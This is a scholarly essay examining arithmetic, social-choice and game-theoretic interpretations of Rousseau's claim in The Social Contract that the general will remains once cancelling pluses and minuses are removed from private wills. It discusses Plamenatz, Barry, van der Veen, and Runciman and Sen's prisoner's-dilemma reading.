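# Game-theoretic and mathematical readings of Rousseau's cancelling "pluses and minuses"

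## Rousseau's passage and what an explanation of it must account for

*The Social Contract* is a treatise on political legitimacy by the Genevan philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau, published in 1762. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jean Jacques Rousseau* describes its central problem as how to reconcile the freedom of the individual with the authority of the state. Rousseau's solution is that citizens stay free under a law when it comes from a will that each of them shares, because each then obeys only himself. He called this shared will the general will. Theologians and philosophers had used the phrase before him, but Rousseau "made its history", as the scholar Judith Shklar wrote in a line quoted in *The General Will before Rousseau*.

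A citizen's private will (*volonté particulière*, which many translators render as "particular will") is what he wants for himself. The will of all (*volonté de tous*) is the sum of the citizens' private wills. The general will (*volonté générale*) is directed only at the common interest. One man can have both a private and a general will. As a private person, he may want to escape a tax that, as a citizen, he wants everyone to pay. Rousseau says in the opening chapter of Book II that a private will tends by its nature towards favouritism and the general will towards equality, so the two may agree on some point, but only by luck and not for long. He also says there that the clash of private interests made society necessary, and that "the common element in these different interests", in Jonathan Bennett's version of *The Social Contract*, made it possible.

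Commentators disagree about what the general will is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts a democratic conception, on which it is whatever the citizens decide together in their assembly, with one on which it is their common interest, whether or not any of them wants it. Canon (2022), in *Three General Wills in Rousseau*, argues that Rousseau used the phrase for three things: an implicit will that every collective has, a will that an assembly declares, and a will towards the common good in each citizen. The disagreement bears on the arithmetic below because Rousseau's sentence could describe either a procedure that produces a decision or one that uncovers an interest that already existed.

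### The sentence, clause by clause

Book II, chapter 3 is about whether the general will can err. Rousseau begins by saying that it is always *droite* and always tends to the public advantage, but that the people's deliberations are not always so correct. (Translators dispute whether *droite* means that the general will is correct or only that it is within its rights. Bennett writes "in the right" and calls his choice "a cowardly compromise".) He explains that we want our own good but do not always see where it lies, and that nobody corrupts the people, though many deceive them. Up to this point the problem is ignorance, but in the next paragraph Rousseau turns to self-interest without announcing a change of subject.

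Rousseau writes that the will of all often differs greatly from the general will. The general will concerns the common interest, while the will of all concerns private interest and is only a sum of private wills. In G. D. H. Cole's translation, which SparkNotes' *Book II, Chapter III* reproduces, he then tells the reader to "take away from these same wills the pluses and minuses that cancel one another", after which "the general will remains as the sum of the differences".

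*Ôtez*, "take away", is both an everyday verb and the one used in school for subtraction. The reader subtracts from *ces mêmes volontés*, "these same wills", which are the private wills that Rousseau has just said make up the will of all. He does not start from a separate, public-spirited set of wills. This is slightly at odds with Canon's view that the general will must come from the part of our interests that aims at common ends, unless that part is already inside the private wills and the subtraction brings it out.

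Rousseau tells the reader to remove *les plus et les moins qui s'entre-détruisent*. The verb literally means "destroy one another", so "cancel" is a mild translation. Because there is no comma before *qui*, the instruction covers only the pluses and minuses that destroy one another, and others may remain.

The last clause, *reste pour somme des différences la volonté générale*, is the hard one. The subject of *reste* is *la volonté générale*, so the general will remains *pour* ("as" or "by way of") a sum of differences. Cole's translation keeps this sense. New World Encyclopedia's *General will* shifts it slightly with "the remaining sum of the differences is the general will", which makes the sum the thing that remains and then equates the general will with it. Bennett changes the sense much more, writing that once the pluses and minuses are gone, "what is left of the particular wills adds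 up to the general will". He explains that he translates *différence(s)* as "particular will(s)" here and four times in the following paragraph because Rousseau uses the French word "in an oddly non-relational way".

Rousseau's "sum of differences" is odd because a difference is normally between two things, and he does not name the two. He might mean the difference between one citizen's will and another's, between a citizen's will and the common interest, or between the pluses and the minuses, which would be the net balance. But *différence* has its ordinary sense at the start of the same sentence, where it refers to the difference between the will of all and the general will, so Bennett has to suppose that Rousseau changed the sense of the word within a few lines. Rousseau may have done so, but this is still an interpretation, and someone who read Bennett's English and skipped his note would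 not learn that Rousseau wrote of a sum of differences.

Another difficulty, which no translation removes, is that the operation has no effect if it is read as plain arithmetic. Suppose that three private wills on some question have the values +3, −3 and +1. Their sum is +1, and it is still +1 after the +3 and −3 are taken away. Removing equal and opposite terms never changes a total, so it cannot turn the will of all into something very different. Yet Rousseau has just said that the will of all and the general will are often very different. Either the will of all is not a total in this sense, or the cancellation is not a removal of equal and opposite amounts. Dobrescu (2010), in *La distinction rousseauiste entre volonté de tous et volonté générale*, notices a related ambiguity, in that the will of all is both a simple collection of individual preferences and, in a way, their mathematical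 sum.

### The footnote on d'Argenson

Rousseau's only gloss on *s'entre-détruisent* in the chapter is the footnote he attached to it. The footnote opens with a quotation from the Marquis d'Argenson, a former minister whose treatise Rousseau knew in manuscript. D'Argenson says that every interest has different principles, and that two particular interests come to agree by opposition to a third. Rousseau comments that d'Argenson could have added that all interests come to agree "by opposition to that of each". Rousseau says that if interests did not differ, people would barely feel the common interest, because it would meet no obstacle. Everything would run by itself, and politics would cease to be an art.

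D'Argenson's own case is easy to follow. Two competing merchants ally because both want to keep a third out of the market, and the third is outside their agreement. In Rousseau's extension nobody is outside the agreement, because the "all" who agree include every "each" whom they oppose. Bennett inserts the word "shared" to help, so that all interests agree in their shared opposition to each one.

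Three households, for example, draw on one well. Each would like to take as much water as it pleases and wants the other two to observe a limit. The other two therefore oppose any one household's wish for unlimited water, but all three can agree on a limit that applies to everyone. The footnote is too short to show that Rousseau had a case like this in mind, but it does show that he was thinking of interests when he wrote of pluses and minuses. In the footnote, agreement comes about through opposition, which the main sentence alone would not suggest, because there the reader discards the opposed items.

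### The conditions, and what factions do to them

Rousseau next says that if the people had adequate information when it deliberated, and the citizens had no communication with one another, the general will would always result *du grand nombre de petites différences*, and the decision would always be good. Cole translates the phrase as "the grand total of the small differences", which sounds like addition. The French means only "from the great number of small differences", and Rousseau leaves open how the general will would result from them.

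The ban on communication is puzzling, since people who deliberate usually talk. Dobrescu takes Rousseau to be excluding only the distorted information that faction leaders pass to their followers. Canon describes Rousseau's assemblies as places where citizens propose motions and weigh evidence, which would be hard to do without talking. Yet Rousseau's condition is *aucune communication entre eux*, no communication among them at all. He may have overstated it, or used "deliberates" to mean little more than that each citizen makes up his mind and votes.

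Rousseau warns against factions, groups of citizens who vote as one. His word is *brigues*, translated as "factions" by Cole, whose version SparkNotes uses, and as "plots and deals" by Bennett. He adds "partial associations" that form at the expense of the great association, the state. The will of such a group is general in relation to its members and particular in relation to the state. Once these groups exist, there are only as many votes as there are associations, rather than as many as there are men. Ten thousand citizens who sort themselves into five blocs in effect cast five votes. Rousseau says the differences become less numerous and give a less general result. When one association grows so large that it prevails over all the rest, the outcome is no longer a sum of small differences but a single difference (*une différence unique*). There is then no general will, and the opinion that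 wins is merely a private one.

Rousseau offers two remedies. The better one is to have no partial societies, so that each citizen judges for himself, an arrangement he credits to Lycurgus, the lawgiver of Sparta. Where partial societies already exist, the state should multiply them and keep them from becoming unequal, as he says Solon did at Athens and Numa and Servius did at Rome. A second footnote quotes Machiavelli as saying that some divisions harm a republic and others benefit it, and that the harmful ones come with sects and partisans. Rousseau's account still requires disagreement, because the general will is supposed to result from a great number of differences.

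### Four questions for any reading

Some readers think there is nothing here to explain. Dobrescu records two dismissals: the political theorist John Plamenatz called the analogy "sheer nonsense", and Bonnie Honig called it "fuzzy maths". Others have tried to make sense of it. W. G. Runciman and Amartya Sen used game theory in 1965, and Virginia Held in 1970 used the economists' idea of an outcome in which nobody can be made better off without making somebody else worse off; *Understanding the General Will* counts both among the "rationalistic readings". Alexis Philonenko, whose account Dobrescu develops, took Rousseau's vocabulary to be that of the infinitesimal calculus. Other readings start from the theory of voting. There is some reason not to dismiss the mathematics too quickly. According to Cahiers pour l'Analyse's *Marcel Françon*, Françon argued in 1949 that the mathematical language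 in the first chapter of Book III makes sense only if one allows for what its terms meant in the eighteenth century and for Rousseau's habit of using *rapport* ("relation") in both a technical and a common sense. Françon's argument does not by itself apply to the pluses and minuses, but *différence* could well be a word of the same sort.

A defence of Rousseau's passage has to explain more than one sentence. Dobrescu asks how the cancelling is connected with the sum of the differences, how that connection lets the general will emerge from the will of all, and how the two gradually diverge as factions form. With the footnote and the stated conditions included, there are four questions to answer.

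An explanation must say what the pluses and minuses are and whether they cancel. The footnote suggests that they are interests. They could also be mistakes, since the chapter opens with people failing to see their own good, or votes, since Rousseau counts votes in the passage on factions. Whatever they are, they cancel only if they have a common measure, run in opposite directions and are equal in size. Two claims to the same field at least run in opposite directions, but a wish for cheaper bread and a wish for shorter military service are merely different, and it is not obvious that either could cancel any part of the other.

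Even if the pluses and minuses do cancel, a reading must explain what the sum of the differences is and why it is the common interest. The remainder may be empty, or it may be just what the stronger side wanted. If one citizen's will counts as +5 and another's as −2, the balance of +3 is a reduced form of the first citizen's will, and the second has no evident share in it. Rousseau says that the common element in different interests forms the social tie. A reading must therefore also explain how what citizens have in common can be a sum of their differences, or give "differences" another sense and show that the rest of the passage supports it.

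An explanation must also show why large numbers, information and lack of communication help. A reading might explain the role of large numbers but give the citizens' information no role, or it might work just as well if the citizens communicated. Numbers also cannot be the whole explanation. Rousseau holds that a general will need not be unanimous, though every vote must count, and in the chapter after this passage he writes that what makes the will general is "less the number of voices than the common ..." (Bennett's translation). In Book IV, he treats a vote as a citizen's opinion about what the general will is, which makes it harder to say whether private wills or judgements go into the sum.

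Finally, an explanation should show why factions do harm and account for Rousseau's ranking of the cases. He considers it best to have no factions, next best to have many equal ones, and worse to have few or unequal ones. Under a single dominant faction, the general will is gone. An explanation should also show why agreement within a group, which looks like a small success in finding common ground, spoils the result for everyone, and why only a single difference is left when the dominant faction still has rivals who vote against it.

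## Removing opposed private claims from a sum of wills

The plainest reading of Rousseau's sentence is as an instruction about numbers. Each private will is assigned a number, positive if the citizen favours a proposal and negative if he opposes it, and the size of the number represents how much he cares. The will of all is the total, and cancelling means removing a group of numbers that add up to zero.

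Cancelling in this sense leaves the total unchanged, as the example of +3, −3 and +1 showed. This holds for any number of citizens, so subtraction alone cannot separate the general will from the will of all.

The arithmetic often leaves open which wills remain, so it doesn't help to reply, as someone might, that the remaining wills matter rather than their sum. Suppose that Adrien and Claude each favour a proposal with strength +3 and Bernard opposes it with strength −3. Bernard's will cancels either Adrien's or Claude's, but nothing settles which. In both cases, the remainder is one man's private will.

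A total also doesn't show whether people agree. Suppose that the three households at the well want 2, 4 and 9 buckets a day, which makes 15. If they all came to think that each household should have 5, the total would still be 15. Dobrescu makes the general point that a consensus on the average interest leaves the sum of the original interests unchanged. Yet Rousseau's distinction ought to capture this kind of change, from rival claims to a limit that everyone accepts.

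### Plamenatz's objection

John Plamenatz's objection to Rousseau's cancelling argument, which he calls "sheer nonsense" in *Man and Society* (1963), can be put in algebra. Let the wills of three citizens be x + a, x + b and x + c, where x is what they all want and a, b and c are what each wants for himself alone. If the private parts cancel one another, x remains. Rousseau writes as if this remainder were the same as the sum of the differences. But the wills differ only in a, b and c, so the sum of the differences is a + b + c, which is zero if the private parts cancel.

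A defender could try reinterpreting "differences." If the word refers to the private wills themselves, as in Bennett's translation, the sum of the differences is the sum of the three wills, 3x + (a + b + c). When the private parts cancel, the sum becomes 3x, the common demand with three supporters. This reading removes the contradiction, but it depends on Bennett's unusual sense of *différence*.

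Other senses of "difference" do worse. If it means how far each will lies from the average will, the differences add up to zero whatever the wills are. If we ignore the signs and add up the distances, the general will grows as citizens disagree more and falls to zero when they agree completely.

Plamenatz's notation also assumes that each will is already divided into a common part and a private part. Robert van der Veen (1980) defends such a division in *Mutual Advantage and Equality in Rousseau’s General Will*. He gives each will a particular component, the extent to which private interests conflict and cannot be reconciled, and a general component, the interests that citizens turn out to share after proper discussion. He adds that one can see only after deliberation has ended satisfactorily that the pluses and minuses have cancelled.

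This is a sensible account of what x might be, but it makes the subtraction useless for finding x. We can't subtract the private parts until we know which they are, and by then we already know x. The account also gives no reason to call x a sum of differences.

### A will as a list of demands

A list of numbers, unlike a single number, can show that citizens agree about one thing while they disagree about another. Suppose Adrien, Bernard and Claude each want their town to build a harbour, which counts as +1 on each man's list. Each also wants to be exempt from the tax that pays for it, which counts as another +1. Each objects to exempting either of the other two, and each of those exemptions counts as −½ on his list.

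| | Harbour | Exemption for Adrien | Exemption for Bernard | Exemption for Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adrien | +1 | +1 | −½ | −½ |
| Bernard | +1 | −½ | +1 | −½ |
| Claude | +1 | −½ | −½ | +1 |
| Total | +3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The harbour totals 3 and every exemption totals 0. Removing the columns in which the pluses and minuses balance leaves a harbour that all three men pay for. This looks much more like a common interest than any result from the single numbers.

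The figure is −½ because Bernard and Claude must each cover half of Adrien's share if he pays nothing and the harbour costs the same as before. Together they lose exactly what he gains. In a town of n citizens, each of the others would lose 1/(n − 1), and the column would still sum to zero. Rousseau's talk of cancelling is therefore literally correct for private claims that only shift a burden from one citizen to the rest, provided that a unit of money matters equally to everyone.

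Now suppose that each man objects to the others' exemptions at −1, perhaps because he resents the favour as well as having to pay for it. Each exemption then totals 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, so the exemptions no longer cancel out, and the citizens, taken together, reject them. A total of −1 gives the town a reason to refuse an exemption, whereas a total of zero gives it no reason either to grant or to refuse one. The exemptions cancel exactly only if each objection is −½. If each were −¼, each exemption would total +½, and all three would survive alongside the harbour.

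Cancelling opposed claims still leaves the total unchanged when the wills are written as lists. The bottom row of the table is 3, 0, 0, 0 before anything is struck out, so adding the lists already gives the final result, and removing the columns that total zero doesn't change it. The will of all differs from the general will here only if the will of all is the collection of three lists, with every demand still included. Dobrescu's remark that it is both a collection and, in a way, a sum gives this reading some support. But Rousseau uses the word *somme* twice in the passage, once for the will of all and once for what cancellation leaves, so the reading requires him to mean a collection of claims the first time and something closer to a net result the second.

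### Barry on claims to special treatment

In "The Public Interest", an essay in Anthony Quinton's collection *Political Philosophy* (1967), Brian Barry reads the pluses and minuses as claims to special treatment. Each citizen would like a rule that favours him, and all the others have reason to oppose it. The claims therefore block one another, and equal treatment is the best that each citizen can get. This reading does not require the pluses and minuses to sum to zero.

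In the harbour example, Adrien would most like to be the only one exempt. His second choice is that everyone pays, and his last is that somebody else is exempt and he has to make up the difference. Bernard and Claude rank the possibilities in the same way, each with himself as the one exempt. The three men therefore have different first choices but the same second choice. Whether each man's objection has a strength of ½ or 1 does not matter, as long as the others can stop him. "Defeat" is also closer than "cancel" to Rousseau's verb, *s'entre-détruisent*.

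Barry's reading fits the d'Argenson footnote well. In the column for Adrien's exemption, Bernard and Claude agree by opposition to Adrien, which is d'Argenson's case of two interests against a third. The same happens in the columns for Bernard and Claude. When all three exemptions have failed, each person has helped to oppose the others' claims, and the resulting agreement includes everyone. This closely matches an agreement of all interests "by opposition to that of each". Dobrescu similarly describes the outcome the footnote suggests as an impartiality that frustrates every individual preference while also including it.

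The harbour illustrates the footnote less well, because it was on all three lists from the start and did not result from opposition. Equal taxation was nobody's first choice and came about because the citizens' first choices conflicted. To that extent Barry can say that the general will comes from the citizens' differences, which Plamenatz's algebra rules out, though it is still not a sum of those differences.

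Rousseau's next chapter contains more support. John T. Scott's *The Identity of the General Will* quotes its statement that each citizen "necessarily submits to the conditions which he imposes on others", which Rousseau calls an admirable agreement of interest and justice. Rousseau also says that everyone applies the word "each" to himself, and so thinks of himself even when voting for all. Both remarks fit a citizen who remains self-interested but can get only rules that bind him too.

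Scott does not think this is enough. In his view, the general will and the will of all differ in what voters consult. If they vote as citizens who identify with their fellow citizens, the outcome is the general will, but if they vote as separate individuals, it is only a sum of private wills. He warns that treating the general will as an aggregation of individual wills, even rational ones, risks blurring Rousseau's distinction.

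Adrien's case supports this point. He supports equal taxation because he cannot get his exemption. If he could avoid the tax without the others noticing, Barry's reasoning would give him no reason not to. But Scott's alternative also has a problem. Rousseau tells the reader to start from "these same wills", the private ones, and if the difference between the general will and the will of all lies in how people vote, the subtraction explains little of that difference.

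Richard Dagger sides with Barry in this dispute in *Understanding the General Will* (1981). He says his account resembles Barry's in outline, if not in every detail, and lists books by Andrew Levine and John Charvet as similar interpretations. He thinks one can make sense of Rousseau's argument "without resorting to metaphysics or psychology", whereas Scott's account rests on a psychology of identification.

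Dagger's own contribution is to distinguish *the* general will from *a* general will, a distinction he finds implicit and almost unmarked in Rousseau. He uses it to reconcile Rousseau's seemingly contradictory remarks about voting. Some such distinction would also be useful to a reading like Barry's, since there is often more than one rule that treats everybody alike.

### Factions and small objections

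Strict cancellation and Barry's reading differ when citizens form factions. Suppose Adrien and Bernard agree before the vote that both will be exempt. Neither now has a reason to oppose the other's exemption, because neither will pay and Claude will have to cover both shares. Each exemption is worth +1 to the man who gets it, 0 to his partner and −1 to Claude, so each column still adds up to zero. If cancellation means adding up gains and losses, the faction has changed nothing, and it is hard to see why Rousseau was so worried about factions.

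On Barry's reading, the agreement between Adrien and Bernard changes a great deal. Each man's claim to an exemption used to fail because the other two opposed it. Now Adrien and Bernard have given up the opposition to each other that had protected Claude, and their two votes carry both exemptions. Equal treatment is no longer the best that they can get. This explains why agreement inside a group can spoil the result for everyone.

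Barry's reading also explains the purpose of the ban on communication, since the two men could not have made their bargain without talking. Van der Veen interprets the condition in roughly this way: the people deliberate in public but do not consult in groups beforehand, so each citizen must speak for himself.

Rousseau's second-best remedy, many factions of equal size, also makes sense. In a town divided this way, all the other factions oppose each faction's claim to a favour, much as others opposed an individual's claim. Two of three factions can easily combine against the third, but with thirty factions a winning alliance is harder to form because it needs sixteen. Once a single faction is large enough to win by itself, nobody can block its claim. This matches Rousseau's ranking quite closely, but the explanation depends on who can outvote whom, not on adding or subtracting strengths.

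Information also matters. In a town of 10,001 citizens, an exemption that gives one man a benefit of 1 imposes a loss of one ten-thousandth on each of the others. A citizen who does not notice so small a loss will not object, and if enough of them fail to notice, the claim goes through. Being adequately informed would then include knowing how much you lose through other people's privileges. These many slight objections may be Rousseau's "small differences", though he does not say so. A larger population also has opposing effects here, since it adds opponents but gives each of them less reason to object.

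### When there is no equal treatment to fall back on

The town could treat everyone alike by refusing all three exemptions, but refusing every private claim does not always settle a dispute. Suppose the three men all want a harbour but disagree about where to put it. Each values the site beside his own land at +1 and each of the other two sites at −½, so every site totals 0. Striking out all three sites leaves the shared wish for a harbour but no place to build it. The men might find a neutral site, draw lots, or have the winner compensate the others, but none of these solutions follows from the subtraction.

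The example also shows that the shared part of a set of wills depends on how specifically one describes the demands. "A harbour" is a shared demand, but "a harbour beside Adrien's land" is not. With enough detail, the shared part may vanish. There will nearly always be a shared part if the demands are described as loosely as a wish for prosperity, but it will contain nothing an assembly could vote on.

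Rousseau claims that a common element in people's interests made society possible. This may well show that citizens share an interest in having a society, but it does not show that they share one on each question before the assembly.

Whether opposed claims cancel also depends on how their strength is measured. Suppose that Adrien is rich and Claude is poor. In money, Adrien's gain from an exemption may equal what the others lose, but half a unit of extra tax could hurt Claude more than a whole unit helps Adrien. The claims would then cancel in money but not in how much they help or hurt each person, and Rousseau does not say which measure to use. Barry's reading requires less, since the objectors need only be able to block the claim, but it still assumes that nobody can buy them off or frighten them. Rousseau saw this danger, and van der Veen quotes his requirement, later in Book II, that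 no citizen be rich enough to buy another or so poor that he has to sell himself.

Even where equal treatment is possible, it may take several forms. The town could tax everyone the same amount, or in proportion to wealth, or by use of the harbour. Each rule applies to everyone, but Claude will prefer the tax on use if he owns no boat, and Adrien, who is rich, may prefer the equal tax. Van der Veen points out that laws can be perfectly impersonal and still discriminate between people on general but very inequitable grounds. He thinks Rousseau confused equality before the law with equity. A man who cannot get an exemption in his own name can still argue for the general rule that suits him.

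In a hypothetical town of 100 citizens, 60 farmers always want to spend the public money on inland roads and 40 fishermen always want to spend it on the harbour. If each citizen counts as +1 for his own project and −1 for the other, roads score 60 − 40 = +20. Cancelling 40 farmers against 40 fishermen leaves 20 farmers, whose wish for roads is no more common to the whole town than it was before. If the result must be something all 100 citizens want, nothing is left. If the fishermen care 1.5 times as much as the farmers and are weighted accordingly, the balance is 60 − 60 = 0.

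Majority rule might itself treat citizens equally if the sides kept changing. Suppose that every citizen had a 60 per cent chance of being in the majority on each question, gaining 1 if he was and losing 1 if he was not. Each could expect to gain 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 per vote, and each would have the same reason to accept the system. If the division is permanent, the sixty farmers gain 1 every time and the forty fishermen lose 1 every time.

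Van der Veen counts a majority's continuous oppression of a minority as a case of what Rousseau called personal dependence, which the social contract was supposed to prevent. He also quotes Charvet's argument that the general will does not give every man a veto, but must have essentially the same effects as a veto if it is to deliver what the contract promises. Removing opposed claims does not give the fishermen this kind of protection.

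The farmers would have a better case if their votes were judgements about the common good. Hatch notes in *A Shared Capacity Account of Rousseau's General Will* that philosophers since at least Barry in 1965 have used the jury theorem to argue that majority judgements of this kind are likely to be right. But the farmers are asking for roads because roads suit them. The town could divide the money sixty to forty, pay for roads and harbour in alternate years, or spend nothing on either. Each option treats the citizens equally in some sense, and cancellation gives no reason to choose one over another.

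## Runciman and Sen's reading through the prisoner's dilemma

The three men of the harbour town settled for equal taxation, but the town still has to collect the tax, and each man would still do best if the others paid and he did not. In *Games, Justice and the General Will* (*Mind*, 1965), the sociologist W. G. Runciman and the economist Amartya Sen put this problem at the centre of Rousseau's distinction between the will of all and the general will. The article, which Waltraud Schelkle later translated into German as *Spiele, Gerechtigkeit und der allgemeine Wille*, uses game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Kaushik Basu (2021), in *Conventions Morals and Strategy*, lists it among a few mid-century attempts to apply game theory to justice and morals.

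### The two prisoners

The police suspect two men of a serious crime but lack the evidence for a trial. The prosecutor tells them that he will question them separately and that each may confess. If both confess, he will ask for six years each instead of the usual ten. If neither confesses, he will prosecute them for illegal possession of weapons, which he can prove and which carries two years. If only one confesses, that man will serve one year in return for his evidence and the other will serve ten.

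The table gives the years in prison, with the first prisoner's sentence before the second's.

| | Second keeps silent | Second confesses |
|---|---|---|
| First keeps silent | 2, 2 | 10, 1 |
| First confesses | 1, 10 | 6, 6 |

If the second prisoner confesses, the first serves six years by confessing and ten by keeping silent. If the second keeps silent, the first serves one year by confessing and two by keeping silent. Confessing is better for him either way, so game theorists say it *dominates* silence. The second prisoner faces the same possible sentences, so two self-interested men will both confess and serve six years each, although both would rather serve two. Game theorists call any game with this structure a prisoner's dilemma.

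Runciman and Sen point out that the result would be the same even if the men, who are held in separate cells, could talk beforehand. Suppose they promise each other to keep silent. The promise does not change the prison terms in the table, and each man still makes his statement alone. A man who expects his partner to keep the promise can serve one year less by breaking it, and a man who expects his partner to break it can serve four years less by doing the same.

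Suppose a penalty adds five years to the sentence of anyone who confesses. A lone confessor then serves six years, and two confessors serve eleven each. Silence becomes the dominant choice, since two years is better than six if the other man keeps silent, and ten is better than eleven if he confesses. Both men therefore keep silent, and neither serves the extra years. With a two-year penalty, each man would prefer silence if the other kept silent (two years against three) but would still prefer to confess if the other confessed (eight against ten). The penalty has to exceed four years before silence is best whatever the other man does.

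### The two wills in the table

Runciman and Sen think that this conflict between what is best for each and what is best for both captures the essence of Rousseau's distinction. Each prisoner's private will is to confess, while his general will is to stay silent. The will of all corresponds to the six years each serves when both pursue their own interests separately. The general will corresponds to an agreement that both prefer and that someone must enforce.

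Pettit, in *The Prisoner's Dilemma and Social Theory*, asks whether people in a prisoner's dilemma should welcome enforcement. Runciman and Sen think they should, and that both prisoners should be ready at once to appoint a third party to make sure neither confesses. If one then tries to break the agreement, the third party may hold him to it. Runciman and Sen take this to be what Rousseau means by forcing a man to be free.

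Runciman and Sen treat the will of all as the result of people acting separately, not as a total. Binding these people to an agreement changes that result from six years in prison each to two. Their reading therefore avoids the difficulty with the plain arithmetic, where cancelling left the total unchanged.

Parts of *The Social Contract* closely fit Runciman and Sen's account. In Book I, chapter 7, Rousseau describes a man who comes to see what he owes the common cause as a gift. He reasons that the others would suffer less from losing his contribution than he would from making it. In Book IV, Rousseau describes a man who sees that he cannot wholly separate his interest from everyone else's, but thinks his share of the public harm is nothing compared with the gain he wants for himself alone. Runciman and Sen say this exactly describes the prisoner who breaks his promise.

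Van der Veen gives a version with more than two people. A crowded community lives on fish from a pond and is close to emptying it, so everyone agrees to a small weekly quota. One member considers whether to keep to his. If the others keep to theirs, the pond can easily sustain his extra catch. If they don't, the fish will soon be gone anyway, and he would gain nothing by holding back. Everyone reasons this way, so they soon empty the pond.

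Runciman and Sen's appeal to the Legislator, the wise founder who drafts a people's first laws in Book II, is less convincing. Rousseau says that the ordinary individual finds it hard to see how he will benefit from the continual privations that good laws impose. Runciman and Sen take this to describe a man whose rational self-interest works against his real advantage. But the prisoners can see that they would both gain by staying silent, and they confess anyway. The dilemma therefore describes a citizen who understands how a law benefits him and evades it unless it is enforced, whereas Rousseau's individual needs the benefit explained to him.

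Identifying the third party is also somewhat difficult. Rousseau's sovereign is the assembled people, and he says that the whole body will constrain anyone who refuses to obey the general will. So the people who are tempted to cheat must also do the enforcing. If chasing tax evaders takes time or money, each citizen will want to leave that to the others as well, and the town will have a second dilemma.

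Perhaps the prisoners could do without an enforcer if they expected to meet again. Suppose they face the same prosecutor repeatedly, and each keeps silent until the other confesses and always confesses after that. A man who breaks the agreement saves one year in the present round and serves four extra years in every later one. He gains nothing overall if he gives each round at least a fifth of the weight of the round before. Runciman and Sen admit in a note that repetition sometimes produces the better outcome, but add that social situations rarely repeat exactly. Taylor writes in *The Possibility of Cooperation* that his earlier book, *Anarchy and Cooperation*, used the repeated dilemma against the view that people need a state because they will not provide public goods voluntarily. If Taylor's argument works, the table shows that the prisoners need some way of keeping each other to the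 agreement, but it doesn't have to be a sovereign.

### One ordering of preferences

The economist Kenneth Arrow had already interpreted theories like Rousseau's in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951). In his summary of the idealist doctrine, each person has one ranking of social states that he follows in everyday life and another, in some sense truer, that he would follow under certain ideal conditions.

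Runciman and Sen say that their reading needs only one ranking, in which each prisoner puts a one-year sentence first, then two, six and ten years. If he asks what he should do himself, given whatever the other man is going to do, he does best by confessing. If he asks what rule should bind them both, he does best with a rule of silence, because two years is better than six. He doesn't have to become a better man to prefer that rule, since a rule binding both prisoners removes the option of confessing while his partner keeps silent.

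The same goes for the citizen who wants to escape a tax that he wants everyone to pay. He would most like to be the only one who doesn't pay, but he would rather everybody paid than nobody, so one ranking is enough to account for his two wills. Dagger saw a wider change in *Understanding the General Will* (1981). Commentators had once explained the general will in terms of "real" and "higher" wills, he wrote, but were now more likely to bring up the prisoner's dilemma and Pareto optimality.

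Runciman and Sen's reading needs only a single self-interested ranking for each person, but such a ranking contains no tendency towards equality, which Rousseau says the general will has by its nature. The prisoners' agreement treats them equally because the prosecutor made them symmetrical offers. Van der Veen remarks that the model suggests equal gains without implying them.

### What the Pareto test allows

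An outcome is Pareto optimal when nobody can become better off without somebody else becoming worse off. Runciman and Sen write that "the general will always fulfills the conditions of Pareto-optimality" (quoted in the original English by van der Veen). They don't think Pareto optimality is enough to make an outcome just.

Pareto optimality isn't enough to pick out the general will either, because three of the four outcomes in the table are Pareto optimal. The exception is six years each, since both men would be better off with two years each. When the first man confesses alone, he serves one year and his partner serves ten. This outcome is still Pareto optimal, because any other would give the first man a longer sentence.

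Runciman and Sen also exclude the outcome in which one man serves ten years, on the condition that the general will never requires anyone to be "the long-term loser" by his own ranking. It may require him to give up an advantage, but only if he would end up worse off without the enforced agreement. The man who serves ten years would have served six with no agreement, so he is a loser in this sense. Two years each is the only outcome that is both Pareto optimal and better for each man than no agreement.

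Runciman and Sen's reading gives the common good a definite content. In 1959, the philosophers S. I. Benn and R. S. Peters had proposed a less demanding idea, roughly that lawmakers should consider every claim impartially before they pass a law. Runciman and Sen want a result that leaves each person better off. But for them, the common good has no meaning where people's real interests conflict.

A zero-sum game, in which one side gains exactly what the other loses, is the clearest case of such a conflict. Suppose two farmers are dividing ten bushels of grain. Every division that uses all the grain is Pareto optimal, including the one that gives everything to the first farmer, and no new division can help both. Runciman and Sen accept that, on their view, nobody may force a farmer to accept a new division that leaves him worse off, unless the loss would serve his long-term interest.

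The exception could cover many cases. Suppose the farmers have the same quarrel every harvest, and fighting over the grain destroys four bushels and leaves them an average of three each. If a rule instead gives all ten bushels to one farmer one year and to the other the next, each gets an average of five a year. Each farmer gets nothing every other year but still has reason to accept the rule. But then the farmers' situation as a whole was never zero-sum, because the rule saves the grain that they used to destroy. The general will can settle who gets the grain only because the farmers have a common interest in not fighting over it.

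### The general will and Rawls's justice

Rousseau sometimes implies that the general will aims at justice as well as the common interest. To find out how far the two coincide, Runciman and Sen compare their version of the general will with John Rawls's theory in "Justice as Fairness" (1958). For Rawls, just rules follow from principles that free people with no authority over one another would commit themselves to in advance. Runciman and Sen imagine these people in a position of original equality, where they don't yet know their future places in society.

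Let G be the set of rules that the general will clearly requires, and S the set of rules that are just in Rawls's sense. Runciman and Sen make three claims about them:

1. Every rule in G is also in S.
2. S may contain rules that are not in G.
3. When a rule is not in G, it can be hard to tell whether it is in S.

The prisoners' agreement illustrates the first claim. An enforced rule of silence leaves both men better off, so each would accept it even if he didn't know which of the two he would be. A prisoner who breaks the rule therefore acts unjustly as well as against the general will.

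Their example for the second claim is a progressive income tax. If one citizen earns 100 and another earns 20, a tax that moves 30 from the first to the second leaves them with 70 and 50. If both would have agreed to this before they knew their incomes, the tax is just in Rawls's sense. But the first citizen now knows what he earns, and the tax costs him 30. Their interests don't agree closely enough for the tax to belong to G.

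The third claim concerns what people would have agreed to in the first place. Some may think that the tax should relieve need, and others that people should keep what they have earned by merit. Runciman and Sen don't believe that ignorance of one's income would remove every such disagreement, because some are about principles rather than who stands to gain. So we may be unable to say whether the tax is in S. There is no such doubt about the prisoners' rule, because both men benefit from it whatever their principles.

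Whether the first citizen gains from the tax depends on what he compares it with. He loses 30 compared with the same society without the tax, but the state and its tax together leave him 30 better off than he would be with no state, where he might earn only 40. Runciman and Sen usually compare a rule with what people would get if each pursued his own interest separately, but a rich man's income already depends on laws that other people obey. If the comparison is with having no laws, many redistributive taxes could belong to G after all.

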